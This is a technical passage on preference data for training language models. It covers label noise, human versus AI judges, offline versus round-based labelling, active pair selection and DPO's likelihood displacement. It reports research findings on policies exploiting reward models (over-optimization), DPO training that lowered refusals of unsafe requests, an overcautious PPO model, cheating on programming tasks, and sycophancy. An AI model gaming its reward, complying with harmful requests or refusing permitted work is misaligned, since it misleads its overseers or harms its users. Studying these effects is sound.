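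This produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no human annotators. AI judges relabelled the remaining pairs on which the best reward model so far disagreed with the existing label. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, kept a pair only if it agreed with the label and either the AI judges or the first reward model did too. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new labelling. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

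The team measured the effect on an earlier version of the collection with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no gain, and the resulting model didn't beat the one trained on the small starting set. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for that earlier model.

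Adding the 14 million discarded pairs to the training set with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%. This fits the noise formula, in which a label that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, provided the developer knows to reverse it.

The team varied the first round to find out which part of the process mattered. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with judging without them.

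In a second comparison, however, most of the gain from human annotation came from giving annotators the means to check the responses. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. Differences between the sets of pairs used could alone account for up to 0.6 points, so unaided human judgement may have added nothing. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had the AI-written notes, and to 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well.

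All these scores are for reward models, so they suggest but don't show that DPO would gain as much from the same curation. Liu and colleagues warn that improvements on RewardBench often fail to carry over to other tests, so they used seven benchmarks.

### The preferred response and the rejected one

A pair can have the right label and still be a poor example, because both of its responses are bad. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the quality of the preferred response or of the rejected one matters more. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. For each prompt from UltraFeedback, a large reward model ranked five responses from best to worst. The researchers then built datasets with different combinations and trained a policy on each with DPO. The table gives length-adjusted win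 rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the preferred response moved the result by almost 11 points, compared with about 3 for changing the rejected one. A further experiment separated the quality of the preferred response from the size of the gap between the two responses. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was about the same, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical.

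Their theory explains part of this. If preferred and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If π_w and π_l are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy learns nothing, so the rejected responses have to differ from the chosen ones. They don't have to be very bad, because the ratio is usually tiny where π_w is close to zero, so making bad rejected responses even worse changes little.

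When Pan, Cai and colleagues kept the best preferred responses and took the rejected ones from the current policy, DPO scored 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone scored 35.8%. In that setting, DPO mostly learned to imitate good answers.

### Learning from weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, reached a nearly opposite result from the same starting model. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, and always treated the larger model's response as preferred, so nobody had to label the pairs. After DPO on these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 63.4% on 11 benchmarks, up from 57.2%. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0%.

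Imitation of the preferred responses can't explain this gain. On a different set of weak responses, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred ones lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score across eight benchmarks from 63.9% to 56.1%, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 64.5%.

In DPO, a policy can learn the direction of the difference between two responses and go far beyond both, as a toy experiment shows. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per response. After fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had 3 headings and the other had 2, it wrote 81. When the preference was reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both responses had 3 headings, it stayed at about 6.

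Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. If two weak teachers have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the true answer, the difference between them has a component of 0.2 towards it, which can still improve a student whose similarity is already 0.8. The teachers' mistakes can interfere, but with many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own. Training must also stop before the student starts to learn those mistakes.

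In 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen models, performance improved as the quality gap between the two models' responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Preferred responses from a model much weaker than the policy helped less. Training on pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter model's response was preferred to one from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse. During that training, the probabilities of both responses fell, which may have taught the policy to avoid good answers.

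Some of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from the tasks they measured. Pan, Cai and colleagues found large effects on chat responses, but replacing low-quality preferred responses with the best ones added only 3.4 points on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 1.1 points on school mathematics. Geng and colleagues averaged results across 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge and reasoning, and found little benefit from preferred responses better than the policy's own. A developer therefore has more reason to pay for good preferred responses when the main goal is better chat answers.

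### Human and AI labels compared

The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave about the same average result. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. If people and GPT-4 made independent errors at the same rate, 65% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 23% of the time. If they share some biases, they can agree on wrong labels more often.

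Noise estimates for whole datasets have a similar weakness. Pan, Yang and colleagues ran a program that flags labels a trained model finds implausible:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The table doesn't show that AI labels are more accurate. One human dataset has fewer flags than UltraFeedback, and an AI judge with a consistent bias would produce few flags because its choices are easy to predict. Not all flagged labels are errors, since people with different tastes also contradict each other. *Two Minds Better Than One* gives noise estimates of 15% to 42% for open datasets, but these figures depend on what counts as noise.

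Human and AI labels also contain different kinds of errors. People get tired, lose attention and disagree, which adds random errors that average out over many labels. A single AI judge applies the same biases to the whole dataset, and asking it three times reduces only the randomness in its answers. Liu and colleagues combined several models to reduce these biases, although models trained on similar data can share them.

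On hard tasks, the choice of AI judge matters a great deal. JudgeBench is a set of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies for judges from 2024 and 2025:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% |

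GPT-4o's labels on the reasoning pairs were barely more accurate than chance. If the errors were random, the noise formula implies that about 150 of these labels would match one error-free label. The figure is 1.6 for o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. On the knowledge questions, o3-mini would still need about 8 labels, and in practice more labels might not help at all, because a model that lacks a fact will usually still lack it on the next attempt. An annotator with a search engine can look up the missing fact.

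## Buying labels all at once or in rounds

A correct label can be of little use if the policy no longer writes responses like the two being compared. A developer who buys every label before training accepts that some may become less useful as the policy changes. Buying labels in rounds lets annotators judge the policy's current responses, but the developer has to keep annotators available while training runs.

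### Why labels lose value

Suppose annotators compare answers of 50 and 150 words and prefer the longer one 88% of the time. A reward model that can only add a fixed number of points per word learns that 100 extra words are worth 2 points. The policy then learns to write answers of 300 or 400 words. The reward model still predicts that 88% of people prefer a 400-word answer to a 300-word one, but 95% actually prefer the shorter one. More labels on short answers would only make the developer more confident in the wrong prediction.

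*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same argument in general terms. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the version that fits the old responses best is not the one that fits the new ones best. Training can then miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on old responses and unlimited rollouts.

The effect can be large within weeks. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared possible replies in recent conversations, and after each batch of labels the team retrained its reward model on everything collected so far. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on four batches from late 2024:

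| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model agreed with annotators 72% to 75% of the time on batches it had trained on, but only 55% to 62% of the time on later batches, even though the next batch came just 25 to 41 days later. By November, the September model did no better than chance on live conversations between annotators and the characters. Users' conversations and the product's features also changed over these months, so the policy doesn't account for the whole drop.

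Singhal and colleagues isolated the effect of changes in the policy with their artificial tasks, which had a fixed rule for a good response. They trained a reward model on 50,000 labels, froze it, and tested it on pairs of rollouts from the current policy. On most of the tasks, its accuracy fell as the policy trained, sometimes to about 50%.

### From one purchase to a continuous supply

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the basic procedure for buying labels in rounds. The current policy generates two answers to a new prompt, and an annotator picks one. The developer then refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far and trains the policy against it. Each round adds one label in the textbook, but thousands in practice.

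More rounds keep the labels fresher but take more computation if the developer restarts both networks from their original weights each time. With N labels in m equal rounds, the networks train on N/m labels in the first round, 2N/m in the second, and so on, for a total of

$$\frac{N(m+1)}{2}$$

Eight rounds therefore take 4.5 times as much training as a single purchase. Buying 200,000 labels 64 at a time would take more than 1,500 times as much. A developer who wants a continuous supply of labels has to keep the same two networks and adjust them slightly after each batch.

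### Early evidence

Ziegler and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2019 by training two summarizers with 60,000 labels each. One learned from labels on the original model's outputs. For the other, labellers kept judging its latest summaries during training. Halfway through the run, they had supplied three quarters of the labels planned after the initial batch.

The paper's introduction reports that people preferred the second summarizer 71% of the time on Reddit posts, but its detailed results give 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. On the style tasks, where each model learned from 5,000 labels, fresh labels made little or no difference. People preferred the model trained with them 50% of the time for cheerful writing and 52% for vivid description. These tasks needed so few labels that fresh ones may have had little to add.

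Even the summarization result is uncertain, because it comes from single training runs. In the same evaluation on Reddit posts, a model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. This suggests that chance differences between runs can be nearly as large as the reported gain.

Buying labels during training also caused practical problems. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training ran as one system, so a bug in any one stopped all three. By the time the team identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The researchers also did not notice during training that the summarizer was mostly copying whole sentences, which labellers liked because copied sentences are easy to check. They concluded that researchers should collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trains.

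Later projects followed that pattern. Lambert cites early versions of Claude, which went through several stages of RLHF, and Meta's Llama 2, whose preference data came in 14 stages. These projects show that developers found rounds worth paying for, but other things also changed between stages, so we can't tell from them how much the rounds contributed.

### A tenfold saving in simulation

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving so far from buying labels continuously. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The reward model started from the same network and had 100 extra "heads", small networks that each estimate the reward separately. The heads start from different random weights, so their estimates differ most where the labels collected so far provide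 little information.

For each batch of labels, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the 100 heads predict the winner of all 120 possible pairs, and the program picks the pair on which their predictions vary most.
3. An annotator chooses the better response in each of the 64 pairs.
4. The program updates the reward model on these choices.
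5. The policy learns from the labelled pairs and from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.
6. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, which nobody labels, and learns from the two highest- and two lowest-scoring ones.

In the policy updates, each response gets a signal equal to its predicted chance of beating the other response in its pair, minus one half. If one response has a 70% chance, it gets +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal. A constant of 0.02, for example, would make the two signals +0.22 and −0.18. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

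With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained by offline RLHF on 200,000. Only the labels were offline, and that policy still learned from fresh rollouts. A simpler continuous version, which picked two of the 16 responses at random for labelling, also did much better than offline RLHF but worse than the full algorithm.

The team also tried updating the policy directly from the incoming labels, without a reward model. The best such version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but fell well short of the continuous version with a reward model.

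A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on human preferences, supplied every label in place of human annotators. The same model evaluated the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit its errors would have received credit for doing so. The simulation left out shifts in annotators' preferences, response delays and fatigue. It did include random variation in the labels, because the program drew each one from a Bradley-Terry probability.

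The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the win rate *w* after *n* labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

using separate values of *a* and *b* for each method. Extending both curves, they projected that a million labels with their algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF. For this to hold, the offline curve has to stay accurate up to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. The result is also sensitive to the exponents. A saving of 10 times at 20,000 labels and 1,000 times at a million implies that *b* is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 2, the saving at a million labels would be 500 times.

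### What the saved labels are worth

At $0.10 to $0.70 each, 180,000 fewer labels save $18,000 to $126,000. To get this saving, the algorithm generates 32 responses for every label, or about 640,000 rollouts for 20,000 labels. The table estimates the cost of each approach, with the same assumptions as the earlier worked bill (500-token responses and $3 per GPU-hour):

| | Offline RLHF | Continuous labelling with chosen pairs |
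|---|---|---|
| Labels | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of labels | $20,000–$140,000 | $2,000–$14,000 |
| Responses generated | 800,000 | 640,000 |
| Cost of computation | About $300 | About $180 |

Offline RLHF also needs many responses, with two per prompt for annotators to compare and two more to train the policy. On this estimate, the continuous algorithm saves money on both labels and computation. If generation ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, its computation would cost about $610, still much less than the labels. DPO on 200,000 labels would cost about $150 in computation, but the experiment didn't include DPO, so nobody knows how many labels it would need to match the other two.

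If an AI judge charged a tenth of a cent per label, the 180,000 labels would cost only $180, and a developer would have little reason to build a more complicated system to avoid buying them.

The table leaves out the time spent waiting for annotators. Buying 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 batches, and each has to come back before the next can start. Eight annotators who need two minutes per comparison would finish a batch in 16 minutes and all 313 in about 83 hours. Leaving an eight-GPU server idle for that long costs another $2,000. But if a vendor takes a day to return each batch, the run lasts more than ten months. Reserving the server for the whole period would cost about $180,000, which is more than the saving on labels.

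A developer could use the server for other work between batches, or send larger batches and accept less current labels. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 unanswered requests queued with the labelling company, so labellers always had work, but some of the summaries they judged came from a slightly earlier policy.

The developer also has to pay for a labelling service that works at this pace. Someone has to maintain the software that passes responses to annotators and labels back to the training program, and check the annotators' work quickly enough to stop bad labels from reaching the reward model. The developer may also have to pay annotators while they wait for the next batch. These costs depend more on the length of the run than on the number of labels, so they are a larger share of a small budget.

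A contract like the one Lambert describes, with weekly deliveries for six weeks, allows the policy to be updated between deliveries only five times. The DeepMind experiment gives little indication of how well such a schedule would work. It included a version with rounds, but each round had 25,600 labels. The first round of that version is the same as offline RLHF, so at 20,000 labels it had not yet used any fresh responses.

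### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer who buys labels during training can also choose which pairs to label, but researchers disagree about which ones are most useful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects near-ties, on the grounds that the most ambiguous pairs are the most informative. The Bradley-Terry model partly supports this. If one response wins with probability *p*, the information a label carries about the reward gap is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair with a 90% favourite. However, this measures how precisely a label fixes the size of the gap. Finding out which of two nearly equal responses is better still takes many labels, and the answer matters little.

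*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) prioritizes pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, because they give a clearer signal for training the policy. Its datasets gave results at least as good as those of fixed selection methods, with as little as one sixth of the labels.

The DeepMind algorithm instead chooses pairs on which the heads disagree. If half the heads give a response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all of them give it 50%, the variance is zero, and the algorithm skips the pair even though the predicted result is a tie. It also skips a pair if every head predicts the same clear winner. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

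Choosing pairs carefully doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Some runs used random pairs of the policy's current responses. Others used the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The careful selection brought no consistent gain in win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long.

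Selecting pairs did make training more stable for the weakest model, Gemma 2B. When that model was trained on random pairs to avoid harmful answers, some runs collapsed, and its average score on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points. With selected pairs, the score barely changed. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which relied on the policy's implicit reward, and that is often less accurate than a separate reward model. Their random pairs also came from the current policy, so both groups already benefited from fresh responses. Together with the strong results of DeepMind's simpler version, this suggests that a developer should pay for fresh responses before considering a selection method.

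A developer can also steer the policy towards responses that past labels don't cover. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method called DEPO, which represents the difference between two responses as a list of numbers, ψ, and adds a bonus to the training objective that depends on

$$\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

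where V summarizes the differences in all the pairs labelled so far. Suppose responses differ in only one respect, by one unit, and V starts at 1. Before any labels, the value is 1. After 99 labels on such pairs, V is 100 and the value is 0.1, so the policy has little reason to keep exploring that difference.

After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DEPO had a win rate of 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% for ordinary iterative DPO. On new prompts similar to those in training, DEPO's win rate was 74.1% and iterative DPO's was 72.5%. A reward model supplied the labels, so labels from human annotators might not produce the same gains.

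### Stretching a small label budget

Singhal and colleagues' method, D2PO, uses a reward model to get more out of a few fresh labels. It first trains both the policy and the reward model on 1,600 labels of the starting model's responses. It then runs online DPO, with the reward model labelling the policy's new pairs. At intervals, an annotator labels a small selection of recent pairs, and D2PO updates both models on these labels. On the artificial tasks, the reward model labelled 16,000 to 64,000 pairs with the help of 1,000 to 4,000 fresh labels.

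On one task, the policy had to fit as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short text. D2PO needed 100 fresh labels to match the quality that DPO, using only the fresh labels, reached with 300. Both runs had also used the initial 1,600 labels, so D2PO needed about 11% fewer in total (1,700 instead of 1,900). It also did better on two of the other artificial tasks, but showed no clear advantage on arithmetic.

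Unlike the frozen reward model, the updated one stayed well above chance and on some tasks became more accurate during training. The updates must come from real labels. When the policy learned from its own judgements of its responses, training failed on two of the four tasks and did poorly on a third. The researchers suspect that errors in those judgements fed back into the policy. A separate model, trained with DPO on real labels only, judged about as well as the reward model, so keeping the judge separate from the policy seems to matter more than how it is trained.

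The evidence on chat is weaker. With 500 fresh labels from GPT-4, D2PO scored higher than the alternatives when GPT-4 was also the judge, but it showed no consistent advantage on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge.

### Using old and new labels together

When new labels arrive, the developer has to decide what to do with the old ones. In the example about length, a reward model that can only add a fixed amount per word can't fit both sets. If it were trained on equal numbers of labels from short and long answers, it would give the longer answer a 46% chance of winning in both cases, which is wrong for each. A more flexible reward model could learn that people like extra words up to a point, but it would need both sets to learn this.

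Larger reward models seem to benefit from keeping the old labels. Meta's December model, trained on all the batches, was slightly more accurate on the September batch than the September model. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) compares three ways to retrain a reward model between rounds. Mixing the original comparisons with new ones between the updated and previous policies gave the best policy. With only the new comparisons, the reward model became slightly worse, perhaps because it forgot some of what it had learned.

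Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, work out how many new labels the old ones can replace. Their method trains the policy with DPO on both and encourages it to explore unfamiliar responses. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, and the old labels give too little information about d_hyb combinations of them. With T new labels, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

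$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_{\mathrm{hyb}}}{T}}$$

On the hardest problems, a method that uses only old labels or only new ones has a shortfall of at least order √(d²/T) with the same number of labels. If *d* is 1,000 and the old labels leave 100 combinations unclear, the combined method needs about a tenth as many new labels. The old responses don't have to come from a good policy, as long as they differ in enough ways.

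This comparison leaves out constants, including a factor of e^(2R) in the combined method's bound, where R is the range of the rewards. If R is 5, the factor is about 22,000. Bose and colleagues tested the method only on a toy problem with 500 possible responses. It came closer to the best policy than either alternative did, even when its label total included the 500 old labels.

Old labels may also come from annotators whose ability varies widely. In his thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) proposes estimating each annotator's competence and weighting the old labels accordingly before new ones arrive. He found that this reduced serious mistakes during learning, again in a much simpler setting than language-model training.

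### What recent training recipes do

Companies rarely publish their labelling schedules. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Many new teams skip human labels and use AI judges or existing reward models.

The Meta recipe is the most detailed recent account, and it uses rounds. The team built 15 versions of its model in succession, and released the last eight between August 2024 and April 2025. For each version, the team did the following:

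1. It selected recent conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and removed near-duplicates.
2. Annotators compared possible replies, and the team retrained 70-billion-parameter reward models on all the comparisons so far.
3. Models wrote several replies to recent prompts, and the best-scoring ones became examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these and other examples, then trained it with DPO and finally with reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts.
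5. It tested the new version on a random group of users for a week.

Seven of the eight released versions increased how much people used the characters, which was the team's main goal. Nie and colleagues also compared training the same model on prompts from the latest version's conversations with training it on prompts from older versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement among active users.

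The rounds also let the team check regularly for over-optimization. On prompts from users, the reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%, and in the user test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. For later versions, the team treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

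In 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2 also collected labels for its reward models in rounds, eight in total, but it did not train a policy at the same time.

Meta still used a small set of existing preference pairs, including data from Llama 3.1, in the DPO stage. The team found this stage an effective way to make urgent fixes to safety and style without overcomplicating training.

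## How the choice shapes the model's behaviour

The preference labels and the training method can each change how a model behaves. A developer whose model complies with dangerous requests, or agrees too readily with its users, has to find out which of the two to change. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that vary one and keep the other fixed, but there are few of these, and most use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

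### How a preferred response can lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the policy starts by writing the preferred response 40% of the time, the rejected one 40% of the time and something else 20% of the time. If training changes these shares to 20%, 1% and 79%, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise from 1 to 20, and the loss falls. This shift does no harm if the other responses are paraphrases of the preferred one.

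In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement and show that it can shift probability to responses with the opposite meaning. They trained small models with DPO on one prompt at a time, each asking for a one-word answer on whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" became more likely. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but other ways of writing "yes" became more likely, so the meaning of the answer did not change.

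The cause lies in how a network stores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each token has its own list, W. The better the two lists match, the more likely the token. A DPO update moves the representation of the text towards the difference between the preferred token's list and the rejected token's list, so the score of any token *z* changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

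Imagine that each list has a single entry, which measures how affirmative the word is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +0.5, so preferring "No" pushes the model in the affirmative direction. If the updates raise the text's own entry by 2, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Yes | No | Never | Odds of "No" over "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
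| Before | 5% | 85% | 10% | 8.5 |
| After | 75% | 24% | 1% | 23 |

Real lists have thousands of entries, and training also changes the tokens' lists. Even so, two similar responses share most of what makes them likely, and the small difference between them can be in almost any direction.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

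$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

H_w and H_l are the sums of the network's internal representations over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. To test the score, researchers ranked all the pairs in UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, though in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

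### An experiment on refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse more unsafe requests:

1. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests.
2. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, and refusals won. If both responses were of the same kind, the preference model PairRM chose between them.
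3. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

Training instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and probability moved to harmful answers.

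Razin and colleagues fixed this by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

No label in the original dataset favoured a harmful answer over a refusal, so biased labels can't explain the result. The result came from using DPO on pairs that were too similar. RLHF might have avoided it, because the policy's harmful answers would have appeared among the rollouts, and a reward model that had learned to favour refusals would have given them low scores. This is a prediction, because the experiment didn't include any RLHF runs.

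Labels can also reduce refusals directly. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena, lowered refusals of unsafe requests by 9.1 percentage points on average. The drop was 6.8 points for a model trained on safety-focused text at the end of its first training stage. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, so DPO probably learned this preference from the labels. A method that followed the labels more faithfully would not help, since it would learn the same preference.

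### Safety tests of DPO and RLHF

Few studies directly compare PPO and DPO on safety. The closest comparison is in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025). Its method trains separate models for and against a preference, then uses the differences in their weights to adjust another model's behaviour. These adjustments balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better with PPO than with DPO, but the PPO model tended to be too cautious.

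PPO's results were also less repeatable. Across three training runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the weight changes for helpfulness had an average similarity of 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO, where 1 means the same direction. Safety test results for one PPO model may therefore be a poor guide to the next one, even with the same data. The researchers suspect that PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward.

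Models trained with DPO on the same labels can also behave very differently. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) trained two models on the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on 500 harmful instructions. After ordinary DPO, Llama 3 8B responded safely to 78.3% of them and Mistral 7B to only 45.2%. POET, a modification of DPO that puts more emphasis on the start of a response, raised these figures to 87.3% and 82.1%. The start matters because a refusal usually differs from a harmful answer in its first few words.

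None of these studies trains a large current model with both DPO and RLHF on the same labels, so a developer of such a model can't rely on them to predict which method will be safer.

### When training sets a model's values

On political and moral questions, the stage before preference training may matter more than either method. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters took during training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

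Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became more neutral, while those trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, became more supportive. These shifts matched the most common position in each dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, many of them refusals, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

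Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and SimPO, an offline method that has no reference model and aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, although after training on UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO, 1 point with DPO and 27 points with SimPO. Most pairs in the two datasets differ in style but hardly at all in the position taken, so their labels contain little information about values.

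To see what each method does when the labels do concern values, the researchers had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive response always won, and in the other the opposing one did. The table shows how many percentage points the preferred position gained, averaged over the 11 topics:

| Supervised fine-tuning data | Position the labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
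|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| WildChat | Opposition | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Alpaca | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Alpaca | Opposition | 36 | 27 | 2 |

In the WildChat rows, which are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the same labels had very different effects. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small changes to its KL penalty. However, in the last row PPO moved the model further than DPO did, so PPO doesn't always preserve earlier values. The Alpaca rows may be wrong, because the paper prints identical changes for its Llama and Qwen models, and at least one set is probably a mistake.

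DPO's learning rate was also 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. These were recommended values, so the comparison reflects common practice, but some of DPO's larger effect may come from its higher learning rate. PPO can also reinforce only what appears in its rollouts. A model that almost never opposes immigration produces few opposing answers for PPO to reward, whereas DPO trains directly on the opposing answers in the dataset.

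Some evidence from much larger models suggests that supervised fine-tuning has the greater influence. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two kinds of model scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, unsafe responses, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. They did not compare preference-training methods, so the result only suggests that the choice of method may matter less than the examples a model learns from first.

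### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes, even when it is false. It is a useful test case because researchers have studied it in both pipelines.

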